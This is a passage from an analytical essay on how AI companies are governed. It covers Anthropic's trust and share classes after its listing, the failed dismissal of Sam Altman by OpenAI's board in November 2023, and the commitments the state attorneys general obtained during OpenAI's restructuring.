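| Ending the trust against the trustees' wishes | A supermajority of shareholders | 85% of ordinary shareholders, once the founders' control has ended |

The listing left the trust mostly intact. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026 and that the listing did not replace this right. The founders' gains came mostly from investors, who previously elected one director through their preferred stock. The founders' votes now decide every seat that investors vote on. The complete redesign of the company's shares would have been a convenient time for the founders to try to remove the trust, if they had wanted to.

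They may have obtained one restriction on the trust, which the company did adopt. The board's nominating committee can object when the trust chooses a particular "designated" director or tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. The employees then decide the matter by voting their Class E stock. An account of the charter by loops from a few weeks earlier doesn't mention anything like this.

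The designated director holds only one of seven seats but gives the trust its majority, because the trust elects three other directors freely and the founders' votes decide the remaining three. Suppose the trustees want to replace a chief executive who is determined to release a model they think is dangerous. If their three other directors agree but the designated director sides with the founders' three, the trustees lose by four votes to three. They can try to replace the designated director, but if the committee objects, they have to win an election among the chief executive's own staff.

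The designated director also has less reason to listen to the trustees than the other three directors do. The trustees can dismiss those three at any time, but the designated director can stay in office despite their displeasure with the support of the committee and the workforce.

There is a reasonable case for the arrangement. Four or five unelected trustees could make a terrible mistake, and employees know more about the company than most other possible referees. The founders have no Class E stock, and a vote against the trust's candidate doesn't let them choose a replacement. According to 凤凰网, TechCrunch's view is that Anthropic has written into its rules the power that OpenAI's employees exercised informally in 2023, when they helped bring back their dismissed chief executive. A formal vote is probably better than a threat of mass resignation, which has no rules and leaves little time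 to think. How often the committee will call such a vote depends on its members, and the trust's own directors could presumably prevent one if they held a majority of its seats.

### How the trust can end

The clearest reported rule applies after the founders have lost or given up control. According to 凤凰网, the trust then continues until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it decides to withdraw and the board approves. The second route doesn't require a shareholder vote. It requires a majority of the trustees to be persuaded that the trust is no longer useful, and approval from a board whose directors were mostly elected by the trustees.

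Published accounts are less clear about what happens while the founders still hold Class F. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the new share structure existed, that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The same article describes an academic paper that argues Anthropic's structure is preferable to OpenAI's for this reason but doesn't solve the conflict between mission and profit. Stokel-Walker found that changing the new structure would need substantial agreement from several parties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

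Mowshowitz's conclusion may refer only to the designated director. If so, founders and employees could deprive the trust of its majority on a particular occasion but could not abolish it. The conclusion may also refer to a broader power, since *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Class E as carrying votes on "specified protections", which could cover more than one seat. If founders and employees could rewrite the trust itself, removing its constraints would be far easier than through an 85% vote, because a chief executive with loyal staff might arrange it in weeks.

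Delaware's rules on charter amendments give the trust some protection in either case, because the board must act first and the trust elects most of the board. The trust would also ordinarily have a separate vote on any change that damaged the rights of Class T. The founders' 50.1% is therefore not enough by itself to take away the trust's directors through an ordinary amendment. A failsafe in the trust agreement could bypass these protections, so the threshold for using it is important.

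If the 85% threshold also applies now, covers all general votes, and counts Class F, the founders have 50.1% of the votes and ordinary shareholders have 49.9%. Neither group can then end the trust alone. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the ordinary shareholders' votes.

This slightly overstates the founders' difficulty, because they also own ordinary shares. Lichtenberg reports about 240 million each, or 1.68 billion in total. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund, which implies that the founders own about 10%. They hold a larger percentage of the Class A votes, because many other shares carry no general vote. Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both in non-voting Class N, according to Zinner. The public benefit fund is also Class N. Excluding those three holdings leaves 67% of the company,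 and the founders' shares are about 15% of that remainder. This estimate is rough because it ignores other non-voting holders and mixes numbers from just before and just after the listing.

| Assumption about an 85% threshold | Founders' share of the votes that count | Share of the other votes they need to end the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Class F counts, and the founders' ordinary shares are ignored | 50.1% | 70% |
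| Class F counts, and the founders also have 15% of Class A | 57.6% | 65% |
| Class F doesn't count, and the founders have 15% of Class A | 15% | 82% |

In the last case the founders' power to block a change is less certain. If they opposed ending the trust, every other Class A vote would have to support it, so even a small error in the 15% estimate could determine whether they can block it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes shares belonging to two charities. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but Amodei's arrangement suggests that a founder can keep control of shares after giving them away.

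If the threshold counts all existing shares, as it did in the 2024 charter, shareholders who don't vote would make ending the trust much harder. With Class F in favour and a fifth of Class A votes unused, about 87% of the remaining Class A votes would have to support the change. If more than about 30% of Class A votes went unused, the proposal would fail even if everyone who voted was in favour. If the founders were divided and Class F split in the same proportion as Class A, 85% of Class A would have to support the change for it to reach 85% overall.

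The trust is therefore well protected against investors who want higher profits while the founders want caution. The relocation critique concerns the case where the founders themselves want to release something the trust opposes. They would then need to persuade the holders of around two thirds of the other votes, and a promise of faster growth might well be enough. Public investors may not value the trust, even though they knew about it when they bought their shares. Shareholders generally dislike public benefit status because it gives the board more power at their expense, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report. The founders and investors would then face the same temptation, so requiring both to agree would add less protection than one would expect from the percentages.

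The founders' pledges might slightly reduce their temptation to overrule the trustees. At the share price on 20 November, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $21 billion, and the fifth left after the pledges would still be more than $4 billion. Even a founder with no interest in money might want to overrule the trustees to stay ahead of a rival they consider reckless.

However, the trust is harder to abolish than a written policy. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause without a vote by public investors. To end the trust through an 85% vote, it would have to ask the shareholders of a listed company, explain why, and wait for the result while employees, customers and journalists watched. Because this would take time, a company in a hurry would look for a quicker method.

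### Trustees, directors and empty seats

In October 2026, the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained from the original five. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined that month. Anthropic had also announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, citing a background in law and international affairs, but Cuéllar was no longer listed as a trustee.

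Because terms last only one year, trustees can leave easily, and outsiders can't readily tell whether the reason was a new job, a conflict of interest or a disagreement with the founders. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the original five trustees, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. The turnover does weaken one worry about the trust, because other trustees chose most of those now in office.

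*Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) reported Bernanke's appointment in July. The appointment fits a suggestion from research on central banks that an oversight body with no reputation of its own benefits from appointing people who already have one. If Bernanke resigned in protest, it would attract a great deal of attention. He has credited presidents with protecting Paul Volcker's independence, so he has presumably also thought about how much formal independence is worth without political support.

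The current trustees' expertise is mostly outside AI. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The lack of AI expertise matters more than it might on an ordinary board, because a trustee who can't evaluate a dangerous test result has to rely on someone else's evaluation, often that of the company being checked. The counterargument is that trustees mainly choose directors, and judging whether a candidate will stand up to a chief executive takes a different skill from interpreting a safety test.

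The trust has chosen directors with conventional backgrounds. They include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whose appointment Anthropic announced in April 2026. The other seats were accounted for, so loops infers that the trust appointed Liddell. People like these know how to oversee a large company, and Narasimhan has spent years in an industry where regulators can refuse to approve a product.

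Jay Kreps, one of the four directors elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026 after two years. Narasimhan had joined in mid-April, so the directors elected by the trust outnumbered the others for less than seven weeks. Kreps's resignation left three directors elected by the trust (Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) and three elected by shareholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi). Under the charter then in force, loops reports, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

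Because Dario Amodei is the chief executive, a vote that split the board between the trust's directors and the rest would have gone the founders' way on most subjects while the seat was empty. There is no sign that the board ever split this way, and the exception for conflicts of interest might have applied to a vote on the founders' own powers. The vacancy lasted more than five months, until at least late October, and left the trust without the board majority it was entitled to. During that time, Anthropic rewrote its charter, asked shareholders to approve the founders' new votes and prepared to sell shares to the public.

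This required no action from the founders. The trustees could have filled the seat themselves, and loops urged them to. They may have been searching carefully, or good candidates may have hesitated to join a company in the middle of a listing. A body can lose effective power through delay as well as attack, and no amendment threshold protects it from delay. If the tie-break survived the listing, a long dispute over the designated director would have the same effect.

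### From a trustee to a release decision

Even with every seat filled, trustees can influence a model's release only indirectly. They elect the directors, who oversee the chief executive, who decides with staff what to build and sell. According to Popular AI's account of the filing, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so their influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice. Anthropic similarly said in 2023 that it expected trustees to concentrate on long-range matters, such as whether the company's leaders had good reasons to test models carefully.

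Suppose the trustees learn on a Monday that Anthropic plans to release a model on Friday, and they think it is dangerous. They can call the directors and argue against the release. The board could halt it, since it has the legal power to manage the company. If the directors disagree, the trustees can start replacing them, but the model would probably be out before they finished. They would need to find people willing to take over in the middle of a crisis, and the designated seat could go to an employee vote.

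Early notice of such plans therefore helps trustees a great deal, and the charter entitles them to it for certain major actions. The examples loops gives are transfers of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares, not an ordinary release to customers. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the prospectus did not seem to explicitly require deferring to the board about whether to release a powerful model. In the 2023 design, the trust's direct right was to be notified, and any blocking would have to come from its directors, although the Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz credits the trust with the power to block important decisions.

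The trustees' influence is slow partly by design. If they could veto any product, they would be running the company without the staff or knowledge to do it well. Their power to replace directors is better suited to a gradual decline, in which managers weaken one safeguard after another over a year, than to a sudden crisis. Directors who expect to need the trustees' support next year may also object to a release without being asked.

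Nobody outside the company can tell how often that happens. No conflict between the trustees and the founders has become public, and the trust has not publicly used its votes to remove a director whom the founders wanted to keep. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Until then, the lack of public conflict could mean either that the trustees agree with the founders or that they disagree but think they would lose.

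## What a crisis showed: OpenAI's board in November 2023

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive themselves, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to work through the directors they elect. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, but they could not make the decision last a week.

Much of the detailed evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018. He sued Altman, the company and later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, arguing that they had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. The case made private messages public and required most of the main participants to testify under oath in 2025 and 2026.

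### The structure before the crisis

In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit to raise money. Investors could earn only a certain multiple of what they put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and could earn up to 20 times that amount, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers quoted by Heath in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in an email published by GeekWire that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and doubted that it was "terribly constraining".

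The board's legal powers were a more serious restraint. A nonprofit has no owners, so OpenAI's directors had no duty to maximise investors' returns. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, told the jury that a nonprofit's directors must be loyal to its mission and may fire a chief executive who isn't advancing it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had understood the organisation to be "structured to resist pressure from investors".

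Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion without getting a seat on the board. Its contract gave it approval rights over "major decisions", including mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. These apparently did not include dismissing the chief executive, since the directors dismissed him without consulting Microsoft.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were all co-founders. The other three were McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Half the board's members were therefore people it was supposed to restrain, and the three outsiders needed at least one insider's vote for a majority.

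The outsiders also depended on Altman for information. Toner and McCauley learned from screenshots on social media that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Altman answered that the release was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. The directors later discovered that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he sat on the board as a director with no financial interest in the company. D'Angelo found this out only because people at a dinner asked him how the fund worked.

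A struggle over the board's membership was already under way. The directors had considered adding an expert on AI safety, and their candidates included Paul Christiano, who joined the nonprofit's board three years later. Toner testified that Altman helped deadlock these discussions and mostly proposed people with commercial backgrounds. In April 2023 Altman suggested that D'Angelo should leave because of a conflict of interest, although the board had just agreed on a definition of conflict that D'Angelo's business did not meet. Toner thought Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. Toner is hardly a neutral witness, but if her account is right, Altman and Brockman were trying to change the board's membership months before it acted against them.

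### From the dismissal to the return

Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, he says he waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several departures from the board eventually produced that majority. At the outside directors' request, Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

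On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They told Murati that evening.

At noon on Friday the directors told Altman he was fired, and OpenAI published a short statement saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Murati had called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes earlier. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. So did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers.

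By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Meanwhile, the directors were discussing a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it and recalls that the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Microsoft's right to approve mergers would probably have been another obstacle. According to Field and Lopatto in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Toner later called the merger an option worth considering among difficult ones.

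On Sunday the board said it stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and members of his team. Microsoft later extended the offer to everyone at OpenAI.

Employees then threatened in a letter to leave en masse for Microsoft. Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* recounts that more than 750 people signed it within days, out of a workforce that press reports put at about 770. Murati signed first. By Monday morning Sutskever had also signed, threatening to leave over a decision he had voted for.

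On Tuesday Altman and Microsoft's executives exchanged messages about who should join the new board. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, called another a "strong strong no". Altman proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director who would stay. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, worried that Summers was too unpredictable, but Altman said that to save the company he would accept the arrangement. OpenAI announced his return that night.

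The old directors did win some concessions. Altman and Brockman came back without their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his dismissal. On 29 November, OpenAI confirmed that Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had left the board and that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer. Altman told staff that the company had lost no employees or customers.

### Why a lawful dismissal failed

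Nobody overruled the board in court or found a defect in its vote. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the outsiders held three of the four remaining board seats, so they could legally have refused to give in. Taylor later testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one.

| | What the documents allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the chief executive | A majority of directors could do it | Four of six did, and reversed it within days |
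| Choosing a successor | The board could appoint anyone willing | Murati worked for Altman's return, and Shear threatened to resign unless he saw evidence |
| Staying in office | No investor or employee could remove a director | Three of the four directors agreed to leave |
| Choosing new directors | The outgoing directors decided | Altman proposed names, and Microsoft's executives vetted them |

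The outsiders gave way because holding firm threatened to drive out nearly all of OpenAI's staff. The nonprofit would still have controlled the company, but hardly anyone would have been left to run it. During the crisis, executives told the board that allowing this would betray its mission, and Sutskever recalls Toner answering that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. A charity created to make AI safe might reasonably prefer no OpenAI to a dangerous one.

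But if OpenAI had been destroyed, its work would have continued at Microsoft, a conventional company with no charitable mission. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and was offering to employ the people who understood it. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony that the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission. Toner added that it made the employees' threats much more credible and gave Altman more leverage.

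Some invented numbers show how much credibility matters here. Suppose the directors give a score of 10 to an intact OpenAI under a new chief executive, 6 to an intact OpenAI under Altman, and 1 to an OpenAI whose staff have left. If the probability of a mass departure is q, holding firm is worth

10(1 − q) + q = 10 − 9q

Holding firm is worth more than 6 only if q is below about 44%. On Friday a director might have put q at 30%, which makes holding firm worth 7.3. After Microsoft's offer and hundreds of signatures, q might have risen to 90%, which lowers that value to 1.9. A director whose opinion of Altman hadn't changed would then vote to bring him back.

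Altman and his supporters, by contrast, had little to lose by resisting. He could return to OpenAI or run a well-funded laboratory at Microsoft, and employees could follow him without necessarily giving up the pay and equity OpenAI had promised them. Microsoft estimated that matching these would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. Nadella testified that hiring everyone was "definitely not my preferred thing", so Microsoft might have hesitated to pay, but the board gave in before it had to.

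Employees had money at stake. Press reports that autumn described a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a long fight over who ran the company could have stopped the sale. But money does not explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever's vested shares were worth about $4 billion, and he voted to dismiss Altman anyway. He testified that he was not worried about losing them and that he changed his mind because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". Other employees may have trusted Altman or believed that the board was wrecking the mission. Both these motives and the money favoured signing, so the signatures don't show which mattered more.

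The board also gave people little reason to support it. Its Sunday statement said that Altman's lack of transparency had stopped the directors from supervising the company, but gave no examples. Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the board and called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account written at the time, reports that even Shear, the board's choice of chief executive, wanted evidence.

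Murati could have supplied some of it. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from her, but Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her staff this. Murati reportedly told the board that she would not stay as interim chief executive unless it could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati's own support would have done that. Field reports that, in Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see who would win and didn't realise that her own choice would decide it. The directors may have kept quiet partly to protect their sources, although none of the published testimony settles this. Employees had to decide whether to support Altman, whom they knew, without being able to examine the accusation against him.

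Employees and Microsoft were the two groups that could act within a weekend, and both wanted Altman back. No outside group with comparable influence spoke up for the nonprofit's mission, and the public it was meant to benefit had no leverage.

### The review and the directors' account

The new board asked Taylor and Summers to oversee an investigation, and they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024.

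According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and described its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith (OODAloop, 2024). Altman rejoined the board, which also gained three new directors.

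The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal is a weak defence of him. The directors were entitled to dismiss him even if they were not obliged to, and few chief executives do anything that obliges a board to dismiss them. Some people also doubted the investigators' independence. McCauley testified to concerns about whether Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had previously proposed him as a director and Taylor had apparently said himself that the two had known each other for a long time. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

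The testimony makes the finding about safety look too simple. A lawyer put six incidents to McCauley, who agreed that each had contributed to the decision or added to the directors' concerns:

- Altman delayed the appointment of a safety expert to the board.
- He said OpenAI's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, the company's most advanced model at the time.
- He did not disclose that a GPT-4 test had begun in India without review by the joint safety board.
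- He did not tell the directors before the release of ChatGPT.
- He claimed that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board.
- He said the legal department had decided that a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review.

Four of the six concern safety expertise or safety reviews. They are consistent with WilmerHale's conclusion, because the directors mainly complained that they couldn't believe what Altman told them, and none seems to have claimed that a particular model was about to cause harm. But a part-time board learns about safety almost entirely from management, so it can't do much about safety if it can't trust what management says about whether a review took place. The breakdown in trust was therefore partly a safety problem, even if no dangerous product prompted the vote.

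The same testimony also weakens the directors' case. Sutskever admitted he had not spoken to the people named in his memo, apart from Murati, to check its claims. He said he had thought he knew what happened with GPT-4 Turbo but had relied on secondhand knowledge, and that such knowledge should lead to further investigation. He called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". WilmerHale had already criticised the lack of a full inquiry.

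No court has decided whether the directors were right. In May 2026 the jury in Musk's case found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted that verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The messages are strong evidence because people wrote them at the time, but the first large batch was filed as exhibits to support Musk's claims. The testimony came years later from people with reputations to defend.

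### Relocation or bad handling

The crisis fits the relocation critique well in one respect. OpenAI had given a nonprofit board the power to protect its mission, and when the board used that power against two of the founders, the dispute immediately became about whether the board would stay in place. Altman didn't need a legal right to dismiss it. The easiest route was to change its membership by agreement, which took four days and required no amendment to OpenAI's founding documents.

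In another respect, the critique fits this case poorly. It concerns a promise that has become expensive to keep, such as a promise to delay a profitable model, but the directors were trying to replace a chief executive they didn't trust, not to stop a release. The founders also didn't act as a group, since one of them, Sutskever, supplied the deciding vote. The pressure that defeated the board came mainly from employees and an investor who had not created it, so an assessment of an oversight body has to consider its creator's allies as well as its creator.

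The alternative reading is that this particular board made avoidable mistakes. It could have commissioned an inquiry first, published a summary of the findings and found a successor prepared to defend them. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, a misjudgement of colleagues he had worked with for years. In the example above, the directors should hold firm if they put the probability of a mass departure at 40%. A convincing explanation on Friday, particularly one backed by Murati, might have kept the probability that low.

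However, a slower and more open process would also have been risky. The board had a majority of one vote and was already arguing about new members, and Altman had tried to remove one of the four directors in that majority. A three-month inquiry would have given him time to find out and rally support. The directors acted secretly and quickly partly because of the threat that the relocation critique describes, but this surprised everyone whose support they needed as well as Altman.

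Better handling might have changed the result, but even a more experienced board would have faced Microsoft's licence and money and the employees' shares. The directors' mistakes mattered most in their effect on how many employees were willing to leave. If half the staff had believed the accusations, Microsoft's offer would have threatened OpenAI with a serious loss but probably not with collapse.

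The crisis showed that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive does not guarantee a board control, but one case cannot establish how often such boards lose. Employees who rallied around a popular leader vaguely accused of dishonesty might have acted differently if directors had shown them test results and asked for a six-month delay. Many of OpenAI's staff worried about dangerous AI, and some might have sided with the board in a dispute over safety. The case also became famous because the board acted and failed, whereas hardly anyone would know if another board had quietly persuaded a chief executive to change course.

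Investors concluded that the board had too much power, because directors with no duty to protect their returns could put their money at risk in an afternoon. Fortune (2025) reported that investors told Altman they did not want to be in that position again, and that OpenAI's leaders came to see restructuring the company as essential for attracting large investments.

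## What outside enforcement changed: OpenAI's restructuring and the state attorneys general

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation and would "run and control" operations, while the nonprofit would pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, helped organise Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the plan would have left the nonprofit with only the powers of a minority shareholder. The nonprofit could no longer have chosen the company's directors or stopped a release.

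OpenAI dropped the central part of the plan on 5 May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits this to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. Jennings has an interest in claiming credit, but she had been reviewing the plan since October 2024 and had hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser to examine it.

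OpenAI's leaders may have had another reason to change course. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk. A nonprofit that controls the company can protect the public from its managers, but a friendly one can also protect those managers from an unwelcome buyer. OpenAI's leaders therefore gave up less by reversing than it seemed, although the attorneys general could have gone to court if OpenAI had gone ahead with its original plan.

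Negotiations continued until late October 2025, when OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, replacing its old ownership claims with new ones. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, this stake is worth about $130 billion, Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%.

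In return, the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. It received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Outsiders cannot judge whether the exchange was fair because OpenAI has not published full details of the warrant or the old caps.

### Why two state officials could object

The owners of an ordinary company can drop almost any rule they have made for themselves if enough of them agree. A charity has no owners, and its directors cannot vote to abandon its purpose and share out the money. OpenAI's founding certificate commits the nonprofit to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the work people do) "benefits all of humanity". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* emphasises that the certificate contrasts this with "the private gain of any person".

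As Delaware's attorney general, Jennings represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general, Bonta, has a similar role under a state law on charitable trusts, which also covers charities incorporated elsewhere that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI therefore could not escape his supervision by being incorporated in Delaware. Both officials get their powers from the state, so no majority of OpenAI's shareholders can remove those powers, and neither can its directors. Anthropic's trust has no supervisor of this kind.

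The power applies to the charity and reaches the company only through whatever control the charity has. Under the December 2024 plan, the attorneys general would have been left supervising a rich grant-making foundation, and only shareholders could have sued if the company then neglected safety. But the charity held its control of OpenAI for its charitable purpose, so the attorneys general could object to the charity giving it up. They had to act before that happened, because afterwards they would have had little authority over the company.

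### What California and Delaware obtained

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025. The next day, Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" conditional on very similar commitments. The main terms are as follows.

| Subject | California | Delaware | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company directors | The Foundation alone appoints them, and it can remove them | Same | In California's version, while the Foundation holds its Class N shares |
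| Safety decisions | Directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | Same | No end date |
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds | Same | No end date; California must get advance notice of material changes to its authority |
| Committee chair | Sits only on the Foundation's board, and may attend all company board meetings | Same | No end date |
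| Overlapping directors | One more director must serve only on the Foundation's board | At least two, including the chair, must do so | Due within one year; no end date |
| Notice | 21 days before the Foundation agrees to certain major changes | Advance notice of significant governance changes | No end date |
| Resources | The company gives the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge | Access to research, models and employees | In California's version, the contract cannot end without the Foundation's written consent |

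California's memorandum ends only if both OpenAI and the attorney general agree in writing. This is much stronger protection than a policy OpenAI could rewrite by itself. It also differs from Anthropic's failsafe because no majority of investors can end the memorandum by vote.

Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance competing interests, but the rule on safety decisions replaces that balancing at OpenAI. Suppose that delaying a model by three months would cost OpenAI $2 billion and moderately reduce the risk of a serious accident. OpenAI's directors may not treat the $2 billion as a reason to release the model now, at least if the decision counts as a safety issue, although directors of other public benefit corporations could. They could still argue that the delay would harm the mission, for example by letting a less careful rival take the lead, and this argument will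 often lead to the same decision as weighing the money would.

A lot therefore depends on what counts as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering other conflicts between profit and mission, such as lobbying. The committee's powers also depend partly on an unpublished board resolution from September 2024. The memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions, but only Bonta's office receives that contract, not the public.

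The notice requirement covers four kinds of decision by the Foundation: agreeing to a change in who controls the company, a change in its mission, a material reduction in the rights of Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review these decisions. The 21-day notice period does not start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts.

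However, the memorandum gives the attorney general three weeks' notice of these changes but no veto over them. The notice prevents OpenAI from making a change quietly. If Bonta opposed one, he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a court to stop it, and three weeks is a short time to prepare a case about a transaction worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The company must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee must be available to do so twice a year. These meetings could reveal a gradual decline that would never trigger the notice requirement.

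### How control could still weaken

Several of the Foundation's powers depend on its Class N shares. The memorandum explicitly leaves "the decision whether to relinquish" them to the Foundation's board. Giving up the shares would probably count as a change of control and require notice, and directors who did it for commercial reasons would risk a lawsuit. But the memorandum allows them to do so, and most of them are also directors of the company.

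According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. When the Foundation votes on whether to dismiss the company's directors, most of the voters are therefore deciding whether to dismiss themselves, and they can outvote the two who serve only the Foundation. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and some overlap does help the Foundation's directors understand the company. Directors with both roles must attend annual training on their separate duties, which seems a modest remedy.

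Outside shareholders have some power too. Not For Private Gain found in the company's charter that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. At the time of the recapitalisation, the Foundation's 26% left 74% for everyone else. If each share has one vote and everybody votes, a group opposed by the Foundation needs

66.7% ÷ 74% ≈ 90%

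of the other shareholders' votes. It could not succeed without Microsoft, because the remaining shareholders hold only 47%. If new share sales reduced the Foundation's stake to 20%, the requirement would fall to about 83%. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors could remove directors they disliked but could not install their own.

The memorandum gives much less protection against replacing the nonprofit's directors, the tactic that worked in November 2023. The 21-day list does not include changes to the Foundation's board. If staff and investors again threatened to walk out, the directors could resign and appoint more agreeable successors over a weekend, as long as the safety chair and one other director stayed off the company's board. The attorneys general could sue the new directors for neglecting their legal duties, which would be unchanged, but the directors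 could lawfully take a more relaxed view of risk.

### What happens after a breach

The memorandum sets no fine and no automatic consequences. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the attorney general reserves all his other rights. The terms apply only to the attorney general and OpenAI, so former employees, customers and campaign groups have no obvious way to sue under them.

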